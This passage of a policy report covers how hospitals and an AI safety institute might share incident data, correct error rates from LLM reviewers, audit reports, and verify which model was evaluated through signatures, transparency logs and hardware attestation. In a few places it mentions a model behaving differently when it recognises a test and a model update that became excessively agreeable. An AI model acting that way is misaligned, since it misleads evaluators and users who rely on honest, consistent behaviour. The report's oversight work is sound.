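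The hardest question is whether to protect the error rate. The patient's lawyers would want to show that the hospital knew 3% of its drafts contained a material error and kept using the system. The hospital produced that figure only because it joined the exchange, so it has some claim to protection. But the rate also shows how safe the system is, and hiding it would protect a hospital that ignored a known danger. The better rule is probably to protect case reports and reviewers' opinions, but not the hospital's own error rates. Some hospitals would refuse to join on those terms, and a pilot could test how many.

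A hospital should also not be able to use the legal protection selectively. If it cites a favourable review in its defence, the patient should be able to see the unfavourable ones.

### Choosing the recipient

| | Institute | Regulator | Independent intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to punish the deployer | Usually none | Yes | None |
| Ability to reproduce an AI fault | High | Often needs help | Needs help from the institute |
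| Ability to order a correction | None | Yes | None |
| Main concern for the deployer | Links with police and security agencies | A report may start an investigation | Whether it will keep its funding and its promises |
| Main concern for the public | Dependence on developers' goodwill | Deployers may hide problems | It may remove details that others need |

A regulator should receive the serious incident reports that the law requires from deployers, because it can order a hospital to stop using a dangerous system. But it is poorly suited to receive voluntary reports of mistakes, as the FAA found in 1975.

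Existing AI safety institutes have ties to law enforcement and intelligence agencies that could worry deployers, even though institutes seem relatively neutral. When Britain's institute changed its name in 2025, the government announced that the institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The American voluntary practices name the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, as a recipient alongside the institute. Without a legal bar, a hospital cannot rule out that its report would reach the police or the intelligence services, though these ties do not mean that it would.

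An independent intermediary would avoid most of these problems. It could receive the identifiable report, ask the hospital follow-up questions, and remove details that identify the patient or hospital before passing the report to the institute. The intermediary should keep the hospital's contact details for a short, fixed period so that the institute can send questions through it, because reproducing an AI fault may take longer than a follow-up telephone call like NASA's. Mandatory reports would still go directly to the regulator.

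The intermediary could be an existing body. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Office for National Statistics can legally require businesses to supply certain data. Its staff commit a crime if they unlawfully disclose personal information. The office would be well suited to handling quarterly counts, but it has less experience of investigating individual errors, so a patient safety body would be a better recipient for the hospitals' case reports. Using an intermediary costs money and delays warnings, so it should be able to contact the institute and regulator the same day about an urgent danger.

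### What a deployer gains by taking part

Legal protection removes one reason for a busy hospital to refuse, but the hospital may still see little benefit in joining. The most useful benefit would probably be a comparison with similar hospitals. A hospital that finds errors in 3% of its drafts cannot tell whether this is normal. If the median among similar hospitals is 1%, its instructions to the model may be at fault, and it can try to correct them.

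The institute can also reproduce a fault and raise it with the developer, who is more likely to respond to evidence from forty hospitals than to one customer's complaint. The other hospitals receive a warning before the same error harms their patients. Records may help a hospital show insurers and regulators that it monitors the system carefully. From December 2027, they could also support the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires of deployers of high-risk systems.

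These benefits have to justify the cost of review. If an hour of a clinician's time costs £60, the invented hospital's 110 hours of review cost £6,600 a quarter. At that rate, review at all forty hospitals would cost about £1.06 million a year. The government could pay some or all of the cost, since other hospitals and the public share the benefit. It should pay for completed reviews regardless of what the reviewers find, so that hospitals have no financial reason to report more errors or fewer.

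The exchange also has to deal with free riders. Under the 2015 Act, the government cannot withhold indicators from companies that share none. The same rule is sensible for urgent warnings in the hospitals' exchange, because withholding them would endanger patients. But the exchange could reserve detailed comparisons and help with investigations for hospitals that submit records, which would give the others a reason to join.

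## Checking whether the reported figures can be believed

Paying hospitals the same whatever their reviewers find removes one reason to misreport, but figures can mislead even when every hospital is honest. Suppose one of the invented hospitals has a true error rate of 3% in its drafts and its reviewers detect 80% of the errors, so it reports 2.4%. A second invented hospital has a true rate of 5%, but its reviewers are rushed and detect only 30% of the errors, so it reports 1.5%. The institute would wrongly conclude that the second hospital's drafts were safer. Reviewing more drafts would not help, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the share of errors that reviewers miss.

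### Five ways the figures can mislead

| Distortion | Invented example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Only willing organisations take part | Half the country's hospitals have an error rate of 2% and half 6%. If 80% of the first group join and 20% of the second, the exchange reports 2.8% instead of 4% | Pay a random selection of outsiders to review one quarter's drafts |
| Careful organisations find more errors | The two hospitals above | Blind re-review; seeded test cases |
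| Definitions differ | A hospital that counts moderate errors as minor reports 2 material errors instead of 12 | Reviewers from several hospitals rate the same drafts |
| The model changes during the period | Two months at 2% and one month at 5% average 3%, which hides the deterioration | The supplier's logs |
| The organisation hides bad results | A hospital finds 12 errors and reports 4 | Site audits |

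The first distortion is the hardest to correct because the records contain nothing about hospitals that never joined. The fourth can happen without the hospital's knowledge. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. They also said that some organisations have reasons to withhold information that is useful to society but unfavourable to themselves. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

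### What companies leave out of securities filings

The reports that listed American companies file for investors provide some evidence of how much companies leave out. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. They matched 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies, then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after the incident.

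| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only seven incidents, or 2.3%, therefore received a substantive disclosure. Two had large financial effects. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving unit, Cruise. The general language was often only loosely relevant, matching both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

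These figures do not show that companies broke the law. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of the incidents were probably too small to qualify. The study also did not cover earnings calls, company websites or press releases outside the filings.

Drawing the sample from media reports limits the conclusion further. An incident could enter the study only if it attracted publicity, the database named an organisation, and the researchers could match that organisation to a listed company. Failures that companies resolved privately are therefore mostly missing. The true disclosure rate is below 2.3% if companies rarely mention those failures in filings either, but higher if filings include costly failures that no journalist covered. Chincholikar and Chawla say they cannot determine the direction of the bias with their study design.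 Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft also account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the study provides little evidence about hospitals or banks.

The researchers checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents without a substantive disclosure. They found no missed disclosures, but calculated that the miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%. Even that limit may be too low, because the check covered only 20 of the 278 incidents with general language, while the other 20 came from the remaining 22 incidents. For the 278, the miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

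*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar gap when it compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The study draws partly on the same database, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result, but both results suggest that companies disclose what may cost them money. An institute should expect a similar pattern in voluntary case reports, with lawsuits better represented than errors that a pharmacist quietly corrected.

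### Correcting for the reviewer's errors

Clinicians' time is the largest cost of the invented exchange, so hospitals will be tempted to have a language model review the drafts instead. The model will miss some errors and flag some sound drafts. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound drafts that it passes.

Suppose that the true error rate is 3%, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 98%. Among 1,000 drafts, the automated reviewer flags 24 of the 30 faulty ones and about 19 of the 970 sound ones. The rate it reports is

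0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0434

or 4.34%, and almost half of its flags are false alarms. A hospital that knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.0234 ÷ 0.78, or 3%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

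The hospital will not know either figure exactly. If the reported rate is 4.34%, the corrected rate depends on what it assumes:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 98% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 98% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 99% | 4.2% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity matters about as much as an error of 20 points in sensitivity, because sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by more than 30 to one.

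To estimate both figures, the hospital needs drafts that clinicians have reviewed as well. Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, n is the number of drafts the model reviewed, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. Clinicians found m₁ of the comparison drafts faulty and m₀ sound. Suppose the model reads all 50,000 of the invented hospital's drafts and, in a separate comparison, flags 16 of 20 faulty drafts and passes 392 of 400 sound ones. If the hospital treated the resulting sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98% as exact, its 95% range for the corrected rate would be 2.8% to 3.2%. The full formula gives roughly 1.2% to 4.8%, which is no narrower than the range from 400 clinician reviews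 alone. Having the model read a million more drafts would hardly narrow the full formula's range.

### Why hospitals should not share one correction

The forty hospitals could save money by estimating the reviewer model's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing the figures for every version of the drafting model. But a new version may make errors that are harder to spot. Suppose version 4.2 has a true error rate of 3% and version 4.3 has 4%, and the reviewer model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% on version 4.3. The reviewer model would then report an error rate of 3.92% for version 4.3. The old correction would turn this into about 2.5%, so version 4.3 would look better than version 4.2 even though it is worse.

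Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal with real models. One automated reviewer graded two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test. Fiedler measured the reviewer's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where zero is no better than guessing. The reviewer scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In the same case study, a comparison that used a shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could be worse than none. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative method that allows the reviewer's error rates to vary between kinds of output, which could help if a model reviews long patient histories less accurately than short ones.

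It is safer to use the automated reviewer to choose which drafts clinicians read. In the invented example, it flags about 2,170 of the 50,000 drafts. Clinicians could read a random 50 of these and a random 350 of the rest, then weight each result by the size of its group. The margin of error would be about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.7 for 400 drafts chosen at random from all 50,000. This margin is approximate, since the 350 would contain only about two faulty drafts, but calculating it requires no assumption about the automated reviewer's sensitivity or specificity.

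### How well language models review

In medicine, results are mixed on how closely AI judges' ratings match experts'. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare, describes an experiment in which a model rated AI-written summaries of patients' records. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while the clinicians took about ten minutes. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model agreed with physicians on 93.1% of its ratings of AI answers to patients' questions about surgery. But *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study, found a low correlation between models' and experts' scores. The models spotted significant faults but often confused the scoring criteria.

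High agreement means little when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 3% of drafts at random would agree on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model that labelled symptoms in hospital admission notes was 99.3% accurate but found only 69.7% of the symptoms that a physician had identified. Two physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.73) only slightly more than the model agreed with one of them (0.69). Because physicians also disagree, the correction formula recovers the rate that clinicians would have reported, which may also be wrong.

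Omissions seem especially hard for models to catch. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model and a senior ophthalmologist rated AI answers to questions about eyes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.79 on accuracy but 0.44 on completeness, where the ophthalmologist and a junior doctor reached 0.57. The 0.44 is more relevant to the hospitals, because a discharge summary that leaves out the patient's blood thinner is incomplete. Models also miss some dangerous outputs. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, they identified 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

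An automated reviewer may be too lenient or too strict, so a hospital cannot assume that the bias goes in one direction. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites research in which models marked exams too leniently. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters marked 28% of a model's legal answers as wrong, while the automated reviewer marked 38% as wrong, often because a correct answer lacked detail. The reviewer's specificity was 85%, meaning that it marked 15% of correct answers as wrong. If a reviewer of discharge summaries were equally strict, a hospital with a true error rate of 3% would report a rate of more than 17%.

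Running the same model twice is a poor check, because a biased model can be consistent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large tests in which models' repeated judgements agreed at a level above 0.95 despite systematic bias. A different model may make the same mistakes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with each other on 96.3% of judgements, but each agreed with the majority of three human raters on only about 91%. The human comparison used a smaller set of responses, so the figures are not exactly comparable. A panel of varied models can still help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which several small models from different families tracked human ratings better than one large model did.

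Agents are harder to review because the result can be right even when the steps were wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* also cites a finding that models detected only 45% of defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct. A bank that relied on a model to review its agents could easily miss one that paid the right amount but skipped a required approval.

### Checks on the hospitals' reviews

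In a **blind re-review**, a second reviewer judges a random subset of drafts without knowing the first verdict. The invented hospital's record includes 40 such reviews. At an error rate of 3%, those drafts would include about one faulty draft on average, with a 30% chance of none. One hospital's repeats therefore provide almost no information about how many errors its reviewers miss. Across all forty hospitals, 1,600 repeats would include about 48 faulty drafts, enough for a rough estimate. Exchanging reviewers between hospitals would also expose habits shared by reviewers at the same hospital.

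If the hospitals compare AI drafts with summaries that clinicians wrote, the reviewer should not know which is which. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked an automated reviewer of diagnoses under this precaution. The physician and the automated reviewer agreed on 96.5% of 200 cases. In 37 patients who had both an AI and a human diagnosis, the physician found no sign that the automated reviewer favoured either source, although 37 is too few to rule out a modest preference.

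The hospitals should report agreement separately for serious errors, because good overall agreement can hide disagreement about a rare category. In the securities study, two people who classified the same filings reached an overall kappa of 0.73. But the second disagreed with the first about all three incidents in the legal-consequence category, which is why Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as an upper limit.

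**Seeded test cases** directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. The institute plants known errors in copies of drafts and adds the copies to the sample for review. These copies must never enter a patient's file. Suppose each of the two hospitals at the start of this section receives 50 seeded cases. Reviewers catch 40 at the first hospital and 15 at the second, so their detection rates are 80% and 30%. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, dividing the reported error rates of 2.4% and 1.5% by 0.8 and 0.3 gives the true rates of 3% and 5%, and the correct ranking.

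The detection rates are rough because each is based on only 50 cases. Given that uncertainty, the error rate could be between about 2.7% and 3.6% at the first hospital and between 3.4% and 7.9% at the second. These ranges would be wider if they allowed for chance in the original samples. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, and reviewers who recognise a test will try harder. Copying the planted errors from earlier case reports would make them more realistic.

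**Complaints and suppliers' logs** provide evidence that the hospital's reviewers did not create. The supplier's log can confirm the exposure count and show the day a new version arrived. If it lists 60,000 drafts and the hospital reported 50,000, a ward may be missing from the hospital's record. The supplier also has an interest in the results, so its log is useful for comparison but not conclusive.

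Comparing two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose staff reported six near-misses and the pharmacy's list has ten, with two on both lists. Staff reported two of the pharmacy's ten, or a fifth. If their six reports are a fifth of all near-misses, the total is about 30. Obvious errors are likely to appear on both lists, so the real total is probably higher.

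**Site audits** are the best way to detect deliberate concealment. Suppose a hospital found 12 faulty drafts but reported only four, marking the other eight as sound. An auditor who re-read 40 of the 396 drafts marked sound would have a 58% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Re-reading 100 would raise this to 90% and take about 25 hours. The institute could not do this at every hospital each quarter, but if it audited four of the forty at random each quarter, each hospital would have a 34% chance of being audited at least once a year.

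The auditor should also check how the hospital chose its sample, since it could review 500 drafts and report the best 400. To prevent this, the hospital could submit a numbered list of its drafts before the institute sends the random numbers that determine which ones to review.

### Auditing figures behind privacy protection

Privacy protection makes some of these checks harder. If the institute receives only a total, it cannot tell which hospital supplied a false but plausible figure. A hospital that found 12 errors could also publish 7 and blame the noise added for privacy, which at an epsilon of 0.5 lowers a count by five or more about 4% of the time. If the hospital deletes the original drafts to protect patients, nobody can review them again.

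Random checks inside the hospital avoid most of these problems. An auditor from the independent intermediary could read the drafts on the hospital's computers and take away only the number of drafts checked and the number of disagreements. The auditor should also compare the count before noise with the hospital's files, and confirm that the hospital used approved software to add the noise only once, rather than generating several noisy counts and reporting the lowest.

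With secret sharing, the auditor must also confirm that the number in the files matches the one the hospital submitted. The hospital would show the auditor both of its shares to add up, and each server would confirm the share it received. The institute would still see only the total. However, the servers would have to keep individual shares until the audit, which would give dishonest operators more time to combine them.

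### Using the results to improve the institute's tests

Once the institute trusts the figures, it can compare them with its own test scores. Rao and colleagues cite research that calls this an evaluation feedback loop. Suppose the institute found material errors in 1% of drafts in its laboratory test, and the invented hospitals found them in 3%. The difference could come from the patients, the hospitals' software, the reviewers' standards or the model's behaviour.

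The institute can begin with the patients:

| Invented patient group | Share of test cases | Share of hospital patients | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few medicines | 80% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Many medicines | 20% | 60% | 3% |

If the test had used the hospitals' mix of patients, its error rate would have been 2% instead of 1%, so the difference in mix accounts for half of the gap.

To investigate the rest of the gap, the institute could run its test cases through a hospital's software and instructions. If the error rate rises, the hospital's set-up is a likely cause. The institute could also ask the hospital's clinicians to score the laboratory drafts, to check whether they apply a stricter standard. If neither explains the gap, the institute should look for features of real records that its test cases lack, and consider whether the model behaves differently when it can recognise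 a test.

The institute could then add more patients who take many medicines to the test, along with outdated prescription lists like those in the hospitals' databases. It should keep some new cases secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It should also judge the revised test by whether it predicts next quarter's error rates at hospitals whose data were not used to revise it, because a test can be adjusted until it merely fits old figures.

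### Telling a signal from a cause

Participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations need to set a baseline for a system's performance and decide how large a deviation should trigger action. The threshold has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the institute tests each of forty hospitals every quarter with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two alarms a quarter even when nothing has changed. An alarm is a reason to examine the records, reviewers and logs, but does not prove that the hospital or the model is at fault.

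A real increase may also have another cause. A hospital's error rate might rise after a model update because the hospital opened a stroke ward that month, or because its reviewers had just received better training. To isolate the update's effect, the institute could have both versions draft summaries from the same patients' notes and ask clinicians to review them without knowing which version wrote each one. If the new version makes more errors, that is strong evidence that the update caused the increase.

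When the developer controls the release, the exchange could also ask it to update twenty randomly chosen hospitals in October and the other twenty in January. A rise at only the first twenty would be much stronger evidence that the update was the cause than a rise everywhere at once. But a credible sign of serious harm, such as a potentially fatal error, should prompt an immediate warning to hospitals and extra checks, without waiting until January. The institute should have stronger evidence of the cause before it publicly blames the model or asks the developer to withdraw it.

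## Putting the institute's evaluation results into an organisation's own records

Evidence also has to travel from the institute to deployers. A hospital may want to keep the institute's test results in its own safety file, where managers, insurers and inspectors will rely on them. Suppose that the supplier of the invented hospitals' drafting software emails one of them a document, according to which the institute found material errors in 1% of Model A's drafts. Before filing it, the hospital needs to answer four questions:

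- Did the institute issue this result?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Does it concern the system that the hospital uses?
- Does the test bear on the hospital's task?

A digital signature can settle only the first two. If the supplier changed 1.0% to 0.1%, the signature check would fail. But it would still pass even if the institute had tested version 4.2 of the model and the hospital was using version 4.3, or if every patient in the test had only one illness and the hospital's patients have several. Which version is running is a fact about the supplier's computers, and whether the test suits the hospital's patients is a clinical judgement.

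Even a signed result is not an approval. The British institute has said since its launch in 2023 that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe".

### What a usable statement contains

A signed evaluation statement is a test result with a digital signature. This invented example has enough detail for a hospital to tell whether the result applies to it.

| Field | Invented entry |
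|---|---|
| Issuer and number | The institute; statement 118 of 2026 |
| Model | Model A, version 4.2, with a hash (digital fingerprint) of its weights |
| Settings | Randomness 0.3; the institute's own instructions |
| Surrounding software | None; the institute used the model directly |
| Safeguards | On, as in the product on sale |
| Test | Discharge-summary test, version 2; 2,000 fictional patients |
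| Dates | 8 to 19 June 2026 |
| Result | 20 drafts with a material error: 1.0% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.5%) |
| Result by group | Few medicines: 8 of 1,600; many medicines: 12 of 400 |
| Limits | Adult inpatients; notes in English; no test of hidden instructions; not an approval |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or when the model or its settings change, if sooner |
| Status | Web address that shows whether the institute has withdrawn the statement |

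The safeguards entry shows whether the institute tested the product as sold or a version with reduced protections. The results by group let the hospital adjust for its own patients, more of whom take many medicines. As in the earlier comparison, this adjustment doubles the expected error rate to about 2%. The margin of error is 1 percentage point either way, wider than for the headline figure, because the estimate depends mostly on the 400 patients in the smaller group.

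A version number may not identify everything that affects a model's output. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that evidence about a running model should also cover the rules and filters that adjust its answers, the settings it uses to pick words, the software that runs it, and the time. Changes to those rules should be signed and logged.

To investigate one faulty draft, the hospital would need similar evidence about the input. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The record links hashes of the original application and the cleaned-up text to the model, the scoring rules and the output. With such a record, the hospital could tell whether the model had left out a blood thinner or the software had already cut it from the notes. Bicakci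 cautions, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

No common format yet covers all these fields. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a format for AI agents that records the agent's visible answer, the tools it used and some evidence of how it reached its decisions. The protocol's software still produces unsigned reports, so anyone who handles a report can edit it. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add hashes and signatures. They say they have not yet tested whether the protocol catches more faults than checking final answers.

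### Hashes, signatures and credentials

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

To sign the statement, the institute computes the statement's hash and combines it with a private key that only the institute holds. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have. The hospital must get that key from the institute's website or another reliable source, because the supplier could write the statement itself, sign it with its own private key and email the hospital the matching public key.

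The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for signed claims called Verifiable Credentials. Version 2.0 became a formal recommendation in May 2025. The format distinguishes an issuer, a holder and a verifier, which here would be the institute, the supplier and the hospital. It has standard fields for the issuer, the subject of the claim, the period in which the claim is valid, and a way to check its status.

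It has no standard fields for a model's safeguards or its error rate on discharge summaries. Unless institutes agreed on those fields, the hospital's software could confirm the signature but not compare the tested version with the one in use. Engineers have circulated internet drafts on signed records for AI systems, but these are proposals, not standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it or the task force advances it.

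### Transparency logs

Signatures don't stop someone who steals the institute's private key from signing false statements, or the institute from quietly replacing an embarrassing statement with a more favourable one. A transparency log, which is a public list to which the operator can only add entries, makes both easier to detect. The web already uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. If hospitals accept only statements that are in the log, a forger has to add the false statement to it, where the institute can see it.

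The log stores hashes in a tree. The operator hashes each statement, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains at the top. The operator signs and publishes that top hash, which depends on every statement in the log.

To check that its statement is in the log, the hospital hashes the statement and asks the operator for the hash next to it. It combines the two, hashes the result, asks for the neighbour at the next level, and continues to the top. If its answer matches the published top hash, the statement is in the log. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 entries has

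log₂(1,048,576) = 20

levels. The proof therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Downloading the hash of every entry would take about 34 million bytes. If the log doubled in size, the proof would grow by only one hash.

A similar short proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so the operator cannot delete or rewrite an old entry unnoticed. The operator could still show the hospital one log and everyone else another. Independent organisations can prevent this by comparing the top hashes they receive and signing the one they agree on. These checks do not detect false results or tests that nobody entered.

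### From issue to withdrawal

In the invented example, a statement would go through five steps:

1. **Issuing.** The institute logs its plan for the test in early June, before running it. On 1 July it completes the statement with the results.
2. **Signing.** The institute signs the statement, adds it to the log and sends it to the developer, the supplier and any hospital that asks.
3. **Storing.** The hospital keeps the original file, the signature, the public key and the proof from the log. A screenshot or retyped copy will not do, because the signature fits only the exact file.
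4. **Checking.** Software checks the signature, log proof, expiry date and status. A member of staff compares the model, settings and safeguards with the hospital's own, and a clinician decides whether the test patients are similar enough to the hospital's. The hospital records who made each judgement.
5. **Withdrawing.** In October the institute discovers that the answers it used to mark 150 of the test cases were wrong. It changes the statement's status, logs the reason and issues a corrected result. The hospital marks its copy as withdrawn but does not delete it, and reviews any decision that relied on it.

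The status check also has to protect privacy, because repeated requests about one statement could reveal which model a hospital uses. W3C addresses this with a list that has one digit per statement, 0 for valid and 1 for withdrawn. The list has room for at least 131,072 statements, which take up 16 kilobytes before compression. The hospital downloads the whole list, so the institute cannot tell which statement the hospital is checking.

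If the hospital checks only once a week, it could keep using a withdrawn statement for up to seven days. The institute should therefore also send a direct warning when an error in a statement could endanger patients.

### A model the hospital cannot inspect

The member of staff who compares versions may be unable to tell whether the model in use is the one the institute evaluated. Most hospitals would use the model through a vendor's service without access to its weights, so they could not compute a hash of the weights to compare with that of the evaluated version. The vendor may also change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the model's name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it. Users noticed that the model had become excessively agreeable, and the company reversed the update within four days, again keeping the same name.

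Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "unbound" when nobody can later recover the system it was about. They tested whether OpenAI's labels solve this problem. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six model names, using the same account and settings, and collected 69,600 fingerprints.

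| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no date | 223 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o, no date | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |

Model names that include a date are supposed to identify fixed versions, yet even the one with the fewest fingerprints had 37. An organisation therefore can't use the fingerprint to match a test result to a model, but the variation does not show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the fingerprint field covers, and a new fingerprint might mean only that the request went to a different kind of server. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and omitted it from its newer interface.

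A hospital has three other kinds of evidence to choose from.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signed statement | Which version the vendor claims to have run, and when it claims to have changed it | Whether the claim is true | Now, if the contract requires it |
| Hardware attestation | Which weights and code ran in the protected machine | Whether they work well; what happened outside the machine | Not yet through the main vendors' services |
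| Repeated local tests | Whether answers to the test cases have changed | Which model produced them; changes that the cases miss | Now, without the vendor's help |

Vendor statements come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect, a weakness that Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. I think they are still worth having, because most changes are routine maintenance that a vendor has little reason to hide, and a false signed statement would be useful evidence in a contract dispute. The contract should require notice before any change to the model, its hidden instructions or its filters, and should let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one.

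Repeated local tests are good at detecting that a model has changed, but poor at measuring whether the change matters. Suppose a test question has two acceptable answers, and an update lowers the share of times the model gives the first from 70% to 50%. With about 93 answers from each version, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in material errors from 3% to 5%, clinicians would need to review about 1,500 drafts from each version, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes per draft. The hospital could run the smaller test every night and ask the institute or the other hospitals for help when the answers change.

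A vendor that wanted to deceive its customers could recognise the test questions and send them to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest hiding the tests among ordinary traffic from varied accounts. A hospital can do this with fictional patients, as long as their details never enter the real files. Even then, a passed test doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

Until better evidence is available, the hospital should record whether it matched each statement to its own system by attestation, on the vendor's word, or not at all. An inspector would then know how much to rely on the result.

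### Hardware attestation

An enclave can link a test result to the model that later answers users. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does this in three stages:

1. The developer can compress the model to fit in the enclave. The hardware signs a record that links the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
2. The developer and the auditor send the model and the test in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed record of the model, test and result goes into a transparency log.
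3. When a user sends a prompt, a new enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log. The answer comes with a signed link to the test result.

In the last stage, the hospital would learn that the model writing its drafts was the one the institute had tested. The approach could also catch honest mistakes, such as a supplier installing the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and harmful content. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 for running the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.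 The researchers expect an enclave with a suitable graphics processor to reduce the 48-fold difference to as little as fivefold.

The compressed model did worse than the full model, answering 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly compared with 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A record that one model came from another does not show that they perform alike, so a hospital that uses the full model should want a test of the full model.

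Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have broken the protections of other enclaves. Repeating the test on several makers' hardware would make the result more believable, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave could leak them.

Later work extends this approach to graphics chips. *KNOX* (2026) describes using a protected processor and a protected graphics chip to produce a signed record that ties each output to the input and a hash of the model's weights. But hospitals cannot buy this as part of an ordinary AI service. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer it through their programming interfaces, although much of the hardware was already on sale. It estimates that vendors could meet a regulatory requirement to offer it within two to three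 years.

### Mathematical proofs of what a model did

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or relying on special hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check.

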